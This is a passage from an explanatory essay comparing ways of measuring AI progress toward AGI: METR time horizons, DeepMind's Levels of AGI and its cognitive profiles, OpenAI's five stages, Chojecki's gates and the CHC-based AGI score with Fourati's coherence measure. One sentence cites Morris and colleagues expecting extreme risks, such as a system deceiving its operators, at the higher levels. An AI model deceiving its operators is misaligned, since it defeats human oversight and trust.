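*AI 2027* also allowed for a trend that speeds up, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less. The horizon then reaches a work month after 22 months instead of 30, and no number of doublings takes more than 40 months in total. On this curve, horizons of a year and a century arrive at nearly the same time, so it hardly matters which one a superhuman coder needs.

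METR tested a curve of this general kind on its data up to March 2025, and a plain exponential fitted much better. Early results also looked bad for the *AI 2027* scenario. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the model's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the accelerating line in *AI 2027* required four hours by the end of 2025, and that no model seemed likely to reach that in time. None did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, only a few months late.

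The same scenario can look too fast or too slow, depending on which of its predictions is checked. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that under the scenario's fast version, AI should already be finishing projects of several months on its own, and projects of over a year before 2028. METR's latest estimate is about a week, well short of that. TheZvi, based on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, puts research acceleration several months ahead of the scenario. AI could therefore speed up research on schedule even if the length of tasks it can complete grows more slowly than the scenario predicted.

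### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Some critics, including Marcus, think it is a mistake to measure a task's difficulty for AI by how long it takes a person, though Marcus admires the care that went into METR's tasks. Fithian's results support this objection for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, where human time is almost useless for predicting difficulty for AI. Outside that range, longer tasks tend to be harder for AI, so the objection is much weaker.

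A more serious problem is that METR's tasks differ from most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists several differences that METR itself had pointed out. A computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with anyone else, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also objects that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, which goes too far, since coding is a large part of AI research. But even in software engineering, most jobs sometimes involve incomplete instructions or talking to customers.

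METR largely agrees about the tasks. It found that agents did worse on messier ones, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

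A plausible reason for this weakness is how companies train their models. They have models practise on problems and reward success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer. But nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Tests that are scored automatically therefore favour the kind of work that models have practised most.

METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, because they had never seen the code. An employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task in 20 minutes. Naam puts this difference at up to a factor of ten. If task length doubles every four months, a factor of ten delays a milestone by about 13 months.

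The gap between fields may be even larger. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is 100 times shorter than in software lags by 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months if each doubling takes four months. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, which would mean that they reach the same horizons as software, but later. AI could do a job that combines several skills only after it had acquired the slowest of them to develop.

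### Is a long task many short ones?

METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into short tasks for different people to do at the same time. A model therefore can't reach a 1,000-hour horizon by solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems, because 1,000 people could solve them in an hour. Debugging a complex system is harder to split up, because each fix may reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

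METR's data also suggest that long tasks are not simply chains of short ones. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. For the models in Metavert's data, the ratio is only a tenth to a quarter. This is probably because tasks of the same length vary greatly in how well they suit a model, as GPT-5's consistent successes and failures suggest.

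This matters to an employer because random mistakes are much easier to deal with than consistent ones. If each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of success and someone can recognise a correct result, at least one of four attempts will succeed 94 percent of the time. If the model always fails on a third of the tasks, no number of attempts will get it past 67 percent. A month-long project also contains many pieces of work. If there are 20, each succeeds 80 percent of the time, and there is no way to notice a mistake, the whole project would succeed about 1 percent of the time.

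In response to questions about reliability, METR says the trends for 50 and 80 percent success rates are very similar, so it expects higher success rates to follow the same pattern. It doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### Does the gap stay the same size?

The AI Futures Project defends METR's graph as the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Its forecasters expected benchmark times and real working times to differ, and Naam gives them credit for saying so. A fixed gap between the two would only delay their milestones, and even a hundredfold gap amounts to fewer than seven doublings.

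Naam's main argument is that the gap between forecast horizons and his own estimates is widening. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own agents to estimate that OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes. The horizons that forecasters derive from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either method predicts.

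The success rates that OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks in March and October allow a rough check. Drawing a curve like METR's through each month's pair of figures gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tasks, but the 80 percent horizon barely changed. The agents improved a lot at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, whereas METR expects the two horizons to rise together.

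Each month has only two figures, so the 80 percent horizons are guesses about tasks much shorter than those in the data. Researchers may also have assigned harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Going from 16 minutes to a work month at 80 percent reliability would take about nine doublings. That would take less than three years if METR's recent pace continues, but about fourteen if the pace in the table does.

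## Levels defined by breadth, depth and autonomy

A time horizon gives the length of the tasks a system can complete, but not how many kinds of work it can do. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework rates breadth and depth separately. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed it in 2023 and published it in 2024. They reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and concluded that a good one should follow six principles:

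1. Look at what a system can do, not how it does it. An AGI need not think like a person or be conscious.
2. Consider both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
4. Count what a system could do, even if laws or costs keep anyone from using it that way.
5. Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score.
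6. Describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

### The grid

The framework divides breadth into two categories, narrow and general. A narrow system handles a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. Depth has five levels above Level 0, which covers things that aren't AI, such as a calculator.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
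|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Exceptional (originally Virtuoso) | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
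| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

A general system's level is the standard it meets on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level. They rated the models Emerging overall because most of their other abilities, including mathematics and factual accuracy, were weaker.

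Morris and colleagues call these ratings approximate, and they didn't use a standard test to produce them. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. But their own rule is to compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, and most people can't draw well.

Competent AGI may also be harder to reach than it sounds. An average lawyer drafts contracts about as well as other lawyers but can't write software as well as an average programmer. No one would qualify if the list of tasks included many specialised jobs, though many people would if it included only things that nearly all adults do, such as writing a letter.

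### Why use levels at all

Morris and colleagues argue that levels let rival definitions of AGI coexist. The claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI fits their Emerging level, while the definition in OpenAI's Charter is closer to Exceptional. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived might therefore agree about what today's systems can do. Levels also draw attention to risks that come before the endpoint. Morris and colleagues expect widespread job losses around the Expert level, and think extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators, are most likely at the next two levels. A government watching for a single threshold could miss the earlier problems.

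These are good reasons to use levels in a discussion, but not to use them as a graph's axis. Morris and colleagues warn that progress from one level to the next may be nonlinear. In a profession of a million people, a Competent system would rank about 500,000th, an Expert one 100,000th and an Exceptional one 10,000th. A graph with evenly spaced levels would hide the fact that those steps are 5-fold and 10-fold improvements in rank, while reaching Superhuman takes another 10,000-fold improvement.

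### One system, several levels

A system's level depends on what "most" cognitive tasks means, and Morris and colleagues deliberately avoid giving a number. The level is therefore unclear for a system that performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 60 percent of tasks and at the 30th percentile on the rest. They write that a system passing the majority of a future AGI benchmark can be assumed to have the matching level. But they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", and say that testers can rule out a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

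| Rule | The system's level |
|---|---|
| Meets the standard on more than half of tasks | Exceptional |
| Meets it on at least 90 percent of tasks | Emerging |
| Meets it on every task | Emerging |
| Average percentile (71st) meets it | Competent |

The table is based on the assumption that the 30th percentile of skilled adults is at least as good as an unskilled person. Many benchmarks average results to produce a single score, but averaging isn't part of the framework. Without it, this system can't be rated Competent or Expert, whatever share of tasks is required, because it has no results between the 30th and 99th percentiles, so its rating goes directly from Level 1 to Level 4.

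The choice of which skilled adults to compare the system with can matter just as much. Suppose one of the weak tasks is drafting contracts, and the system beats 30 of 100 practising lawyers. If the testers add 100 law students and the system beats 90 of them, it beats 120 of 200 people and moves from the 30th to the 60th percentile. If the same thing happens on every weak task, the system becomes Competent even under the strictest rule.

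A narrower comparison group can lower a system's level. Suppose a system beats 990 of 1,000 people who have studied mathematics, and the ten who beat it are all professional mathematicians. If the group includes 50 professionals, the system is only at the 80th percentile among them, which is Competent. GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam halved for the same reason. Morris and colleagues give one example of whom to include. They say a test of English writing should use adults who are literate and fluent in English, a much larger and less skilled group than professional writers.

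The testers also have to decide what counts as one task. The system might be strong at algebra, geometry, statistics and programming in three languages, and weak at reading charts, remembering a long conversation, noticing that a customer is upset and learning an unfamiliar game. That makes six strong tasks out of ten. If the testers merge the strong tasks into "mathematics" and "programming", only two of six are strong, and the system is Emerging even under the majority rule. If they split each strong task into six topics, 36 of 40 are strong, and the system is Exceptional even under the 90 percent rule.

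Once the testers have fixed the tasks, the comparison groups and the share of tasks required, a system that reaches one level meets every lower one, because any result at the 99th percentile also meets the standards for the 90th and 50th. Under the majority rule, however, an Exceptional system could be worse than an unskilled person at a large minority of tasks.

Critics can fairly object that the levels remain matters of judgement until someone builds a test set. Morris and colleagues largely accept this. They say unambiguous ratings need a standard benchmark, but they didn't propose one because they thought many fields and organisations should help choose the tasks. They want a "living" benchmark that testers keep extending, so a system's level could change when the tasks do. Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework is a step towards such tests.

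The objection is serious for a law or contract that takes effect at a certain level, but it matters less when the differences between systems are huge. People can see without a test set that Stockfish, a chess program, is narrow and extremely good, while the first ChatGPT was broad and often wrong.

### Autonomy and the driving analogy

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale. At Level 0, people do everything themselves. From Level 1 to Level 5, AI is a tool for routine parts of a task, a consultant that does substantial work when asked, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads while a person gives guidance, and a fully autonomous agent. They expected fully autonomous agents to become practical only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence.

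Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people still decide how much to allow. Even if cars could drive themselves everywhere, a driving examiner would still need a car that the candidate has to drive. An autonomy level therefore describes how a system is used, and the same system can be used at several levels. Fortune (2026) reports that some OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. People still decide what to research.

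Measuring autonomy would mean recording who sets the goals, who does each part of the work and how often a person steps in. OpenAI has published some of this information for its own researchers. A system could reach a higher level of autonomy without being good at a lower one. For example, an agent might run a warehouse overnight and call the manager when necessary, but be bad at working with the manager to plan next year's stock.

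The framework is modeled on the standard scale of driving automation, which also runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car can steer and brake, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 4 it needs no driver under certain conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. These levels describe how the work is divided between car and driver, not how well either drives, so the analogy suits the autonomy scale much better than the performance grid. Driving is also a single, familiar job, whereas there is no agreed list of tasks that a system must perform to count as general.

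### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a scale of its own. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving*, executives and other senior leaders drew up five levels:

1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.
3. Agents can spend several days taking actions for a user.
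4. Innovators can come up with new innovations.
5. Organizations can do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI placed itself at Level 1, close to Level 2. It also posted on X that the levels were "a work in progress" and that it would share more soon (Fanatical Futurist, *AI and intelligence*, 2024).

This scale orders kinds of use rather than degrees of skill, so a system could easily skip steps. A human assistant can organise a week of travel without being able to solve doctoral-level problems, and an AI assistant might do the same. A courier company does the work of an organisation without inventing anything. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) quotes an OpenAI document that describes Level 4 more loosely, as "AI that can aid in invention". AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, arguably met that standard before ChatGPT existed, even though it can't hold a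 conversation.

The list has been a good forecast of what OpenAI and its rivals would build next. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, within months, and agents that work for hours followed. AI has also helped mathematicians prove new results, which surely counts as innovation. But it is hard to say when any stage was complete. Level 3 covers work lasting several days, and OpenAI's agents still can't finish most four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own.

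Each stage would need its own kind of test. For Reasoners, the science questions in GPQA allow a comparison with people who have doctorates, and the best models now score higher than specialists. But GPQA covers only one kind of problem, and Axios suggests that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI. For Agents, METR's time horizons measure something close, but OpenAI's description doesn't include a success rate. A test for Level 5 would have to specify the organisation, since a corner shop is much easier to run than an airline. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale.

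Even the word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) note that people use it for a system that calls a tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps, and one that adapts over time. They found no standard set of methods for measuring agents' traits and began compiling one.

OpenAI has since used other yardsticks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes milestones named after jobs, the "research intern" and the automated AI researcher. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI also proposed a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers perplexity, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds.

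Perplexity is e raised to the power of a model's loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers can measure it precisely, and on a fixed text a model can't pass a stricter threshold while failing an easier one. But as with loss, developers can't tell from a threshold of 5 or 4 what the model will be able to do.

### Degrees of generality

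*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) divides generality into five degrees above a null value, G.0, whereas DeepMind uses two columns. An agent at G.1 masters one task, such as a single game, and one at G.2 masters a set of closely related tasks. G.3 covers several domains that require different mental abilities, G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them.

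They also rate autonomy from 0 to 5, on a scale adapted from driving automation. Two other ratings cover the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue and its efficacy, meaning how much it can affect its surroundings and how consequential those surroundings are.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Waymo driverless car | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
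| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The Waymo car is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but less general, so a graph with one axis could rank either one higher. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regulators to use all four ratings to decide how much oversight a system needs. They don't treat a higher rating as a goal, and they think full autonomy is undesirable unless developers tightly limit what the system can do.

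These ratings are also judgements. Measuring generality would require a list of cognitive domains and a standard of success in each, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel provide neither. G.3 covers anything from two domains to almost half of them, which is partly why ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a rating. For goal complexity, they suggest a more concrete proxy, how long the tasks take people, which METR measures.

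A system can also reach G.3 without meeting the standard for G.1. The descriptions of G.1 and G.2 require mastery, while the one for G.3 requires only that the agent "operate successfully". ChatGPT-3.5 qualified for G.3, although it had not mastered any task the way AlphaGo mastered Go.

### Numerical gates

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) tries to replace such judgements with numbers. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they can use. Chojecki scores ten properties from 0 to 1 and sets a minimum score, or gate, for each level. The table shows five of the ten.

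| | AAI-2, "Self-Improving AI" | AAI-3, "Baby AGI" | AAI-4, "Full AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Generality | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Self-revision | above 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

He also combines the ten scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven systems and gives zero if any score is zero. With equal weights, nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give 0.72, compared with an ordinary average of 0.82.

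Generality starts as the share of task families in which a system's average result reaches a set standard. If that standard is the median professional, the system from the earlier example reaches it in 60 percent of families. It would pass the generality gate for AAI-3 and fail the one for AAI-4. This looks like the definite answer that DeepMind's grid couldn't give, but Chojecki first rescales each raw result r with the formula

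score = (r − L) / (U − L),

where L is a baseline, such as a well-tuned language model, and U is a target, such as a team of experts. With L at 0 and U at 1, the score stays at 0.6. With L at 0.5 and U at 0.9 it falls to 0.25, which is too low even for AAI-2. Testers would have to publish L and U and keep them fixed for a period, but they would still have to choose them.

The higher levels also require a system to keep improving itself. A system that did every job as well as a professional but never improved itself would count as AGI under most definitions but not under Chojecki's. The levels aren't strictly cumulative. AAI-1 requires a self-revision score of exactly zero, so any system that reaches AAI-2 fails the conditions for AAI-1. Chojecki avoids a contradiction by assigning each system the highest level whose gates it passes.

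He doesn't evaluate any real systems. The scores in his examples are synthetic, and he leaves the benchmark to future work. About two weeks later, Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, described a stricter version that rates each family of abilities by the system's worst result on any of its tests and requires a pass in every family. Adding a test can then lower a score but never raise it. The labels changed as well. AAI-2, which had meant an AI that improves itself, now meant a broadly capable assistant with a short memory.

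Chojecki also proves a theorem that a system at AAI-3 will, under certain conditions, reach AAI-4 and then superintelligence in finite time. One condition is that every score below its gate keeps rising by at least a fixed amount for each unit of resources the system uses. If the planning score has to rise from 0.7 to 0.9 and gains at least 0.01 per unit, it will get there within 20 units. The arithmetic is sound, but a forecaster would need evidence that the scores will keep rising at that rate, which is an assumption of the theorem.

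## Scores built on human cognitive tests

The Levels of AGI framework rates a system on "most" cognitive tasks but doesn't specify which ones. Psychologists have been classifying human mental abilities for more than a century, and two recent proposals draw on their work. One combines scores on ten abilities into a single percentage. The other, from Google DeepMind, compares a system with people on ten faculties and reports each result separately.

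### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The percentage comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges human mental abilities in three layers. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering the gist of a story, are at the bottom.

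Psychologists mapped human cognitive abilities with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests whose scores correlate. Suppose 1,000 people take two vocabulary tests and two mental rotation tests, in which they imagine turning a shape. The correlation is 0.7 between the two vocabulary tests and between the two rotation tests, but only 0.3 between a vocabulary test and a rotation test. Factor analysis would explain this pattern with two broad abilities, one verbal and one spatial. Because the 0.3 correlation is positive, people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the other, and psychologists summarise that tendency as general intelligence.

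In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They say almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give in person now follow it, at least implicitly. They also refer readers to the theory's critics.

### Ten abilities, one total

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They adapt tests that psychologists use on people to measure ten broad abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence. Each ability contributes up to 10 percent to the AGI score, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

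| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
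| Long-term memory storage | recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy a passage quickly; react to a sound | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has parts worth a fixed number of points. In memory retrieval, for example, GPT-5 scored four of the six points for producing ideas fluently and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). In auditory processing, it got full marks for recognising speech but nothing for rhythm or musical judgement.

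Graders score a model by hand on a list of tasks with no fixed set of questions, so two graders can reach different totals for the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the lack of fixed questions a strength because testers can use the best tests available at the time, and companies can't raise their scores just by training on one dataset.

Full marks represent a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. Many graduates would lose points on some items, such as describing the role of Iran's Guardian Council, so GPT-5's score of 57 doesn't mean that it was 57 percent as capable as an ordinary graduate. Burnell and colleagues, who wrote DeepMind's framework, criticize earlier proposals, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

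### Averages and weakest links

Because every ability has the same weight, the total is the average of the ten scores, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 percent and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Chojecki's scale uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Low scores reduce it much more than they reduce the average. GPT-5's average is 57, but its geometric mean is 0 because it scored zero for memory storage.

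Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places both on one scale with the formula

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where the s are the ten scores and p sets how much a strength can compensate for a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. For a system with just two abilities, at 90 and 10, the four results are 50, 30, 18 and 10.

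Fourati averages M(p) over values of p from −1 to 1 instead of picking one. The result is the coherence score, which rewards balance.

| | Average (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati gives GPT-5's average as 58 instead of 57. The geometric mean of 16 is an artefact, because Fourati replaces each zero score with one millionth to keep the mean from being zero. A replacement value a thousand times smaller would halve the mean to about 8.

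The case for a strict rule is that abilities depend on one another. Fourati notes that limits on working memory and processing speed can hold back children's reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. A system that forgot everything overnight could hardly manage a project lasting weeks, even if it was brilliant at mathematics.

But not every weakness is a bottleneck. A blind lawyer who scored zero for visual processing would have a geometric mean of zero, however good they were at everything else. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Whether a weakness matters depends on the job, which no value of p takes into account.

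Strict rules are also very sensitive to how testers divide up the abilities, because a tester who splits any ability finely enough will eventually find a zero. GPT-4 got full marks for four of the five parts of general knowledge and none for the fifth, culture. Its average for knowledge is therefore 80, but Fourati's geometric mean for the same five parts is 6.

Fourati argues that the coherence score is more realistic because it is close to the models' scores on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 percent on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6 percent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, so the match could easily be a coincidence. A score on ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't measure how close a system is to AGI, since a system can be built to solve those puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*,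 reports that the best entry in this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 percent last year.

### A line through two totals

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The AGI score rose by 30 points in those 29 months, and 43 points remained. At the same rate they would take

43 × 29 / 30 ≈ 42 months,

so a straight line reaches 100 percent in early 2029. The coherence score rose from 7 to 24 over the same period. A line through those two numbers needs another 130 months and reaches 100 in mid-2036. Both lines describe the same two models and use the same tests.

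Two points always lie on a straight line, so they can't show whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website lists scores for the same two models. A total score for a third model, released between those two or after them, would allow at least a basic test of whether progress follows a straight line.

The date also depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, and say other choices could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4 would score 21 and GPT-5 would score 44, and the line would reach 100 in May 2031. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, the scores would be 35 and 66, and the line would reach 100 in March 2028.

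A more serious problem is that the 30-point gain was uneven. Ten points came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 has full marks and can't gain any more. Another ten came from vision and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked entirely. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve at all, and they account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacks.

If each ability kept improving at its own rate until it reached full marks, on-the-spot reasoning would get there within about a year of GPT-5's release, and working memory would be the last, in late 2032. The total would then stay at 77, because three abilities would never have improved. A graph of the weakest ability would be flat at zero throughout.

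That isn't a sensible forecast either. The score for on-the-spot reasoning was zero in 2023, and no one could have guessed from that number alone that it would reach 7 out of 10 within two and a half years. Researchers work hardest on whatever is holding their models back, so an ability can stay at zero for years and then improve quickly, which would make the coherence score jump. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its average would rise by only three points, but its coherence score under Fourati's formula would rise from 24 to about 55.

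### A forecast by bottleneck

A better way to use the ten scores is to ask what it would take to fix each weakness. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), written with substantial input from Hendrycks, does this. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50 percent chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Others who worked on the definition may not share his estimates.

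The straight line reaches 95 percent around September 2028, close to the date by which Khoja gives even odds of reaching that score. But Khoja's forecast doesn't depend on the line, and its 95 percent threshold avoids much of the problem with averages. A system can score 57 percent with a zero in one ability. Half marks in any ability lowers the total by five points, so a system above 95 percent must have more than half marks in all of them.

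Khoja and Hiscott sort the advances needed into three sizes, from smallest to largest: ordinary research and engineering, breakthroughs like OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and changes that reshape the field, as the pretrained Transformer did. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except one.

| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent and GPT-5 scored 70.8; people average 88.9 | ordinary |
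| Intuitive physics | The best models were barely better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible | ordinary |
| Spatial memory | GPT-4o scored 38.8 percent and GPT-5 scored 59.7, still below people | ordinary |
| Hallucinations | GPT-5 made up answers to over 30 percent of hard factual questions; Claude models did so far less often | ordinary |
| Hearing and speech | A start-up's voice models were well ahead of those from the leading companies | ordinary |
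| Long-term memory storage | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | breakthrough |

The evidence is strongest for hallucinations and speech, because another company had already done much better than OpenAI on both, so closing those gaps mostly meant catching up. Two scores on a spatial test are weaker evidence, though they show a large improvement. Intuitive physics had hardly any progress to extrapolate. Khoja and Hiscott would not be surprised if ordinary work led to significant improvements, but they acknowledge that researchers such as Yann LeCun think more fundamental advances may be needed.

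Memory storage is the least certain. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are frozen after training, so it starts each session without what it learned in the last one. A long context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) helps within a session, but Khoja and Hiscott think it is impractical over weeks or months. They suggest that a model might need to keep updating its weights. They are optimistic because the leading companies are now working on the problem and have ideas that sound close to existing methods. This makes a breakthrough plausible but doesn't show when it will come.

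Besides memory storage, GPT-5 fell well short in six abilities. If each independently had a 95 percent chance of being fixed by the end of 2028, the chance of fixing all six would be about 74 percent. The breakthrough in memory would then need odds of about 68 percent for the overall odds to be 50 percent. This is a rough estimate, and the required odds could be lower, because better vision would help with several of the six at once, and a model can score above 95 percent with a few flaws left.

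DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, named the same bottleneck in February 2026. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he said that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", and expected AGI in five to eight years, or between 2031 and 2034. His date is later partly because he wants AGI to show "true creativity", such as coming up with the right scientific question as well as answering it, a requirement the AGI score doesn't include.

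In a note on a repost of his article with Hiscott, Khoja keeps the same odds but says the latest models have made him more confident. Recent results on reasoning support him. GPT-5 lost points on finding hidden rules and on adapting when the rules are never stated. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, though only with a special test setup. That benchmark puts a system into interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. Vision seems to be improving more slowly. In Google's November 2026 tests on easy questions, visual perception still caused most of the leading models' mistakes.

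### DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues published DeepMind's alternative in March 2026. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties that draw on several of the basic ones.

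The list differs from the AGI score's in how it treats speed and social cognition. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI score, but Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a faculty and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and the network connection. They list social cognition as its own faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several abilities, counting reading facial expressions as vision, for example, and working out what someone else believes as reasoning.

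The DeepMind team wants testers to keep the tasks private, so that no model can train on them, and to have an independent party check the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to hard for people and come in several formats, since a model may do better on multiple-choice questions than on the same questions without options. Testers would then give the tasks to a representative sample of adults and calculate what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty.

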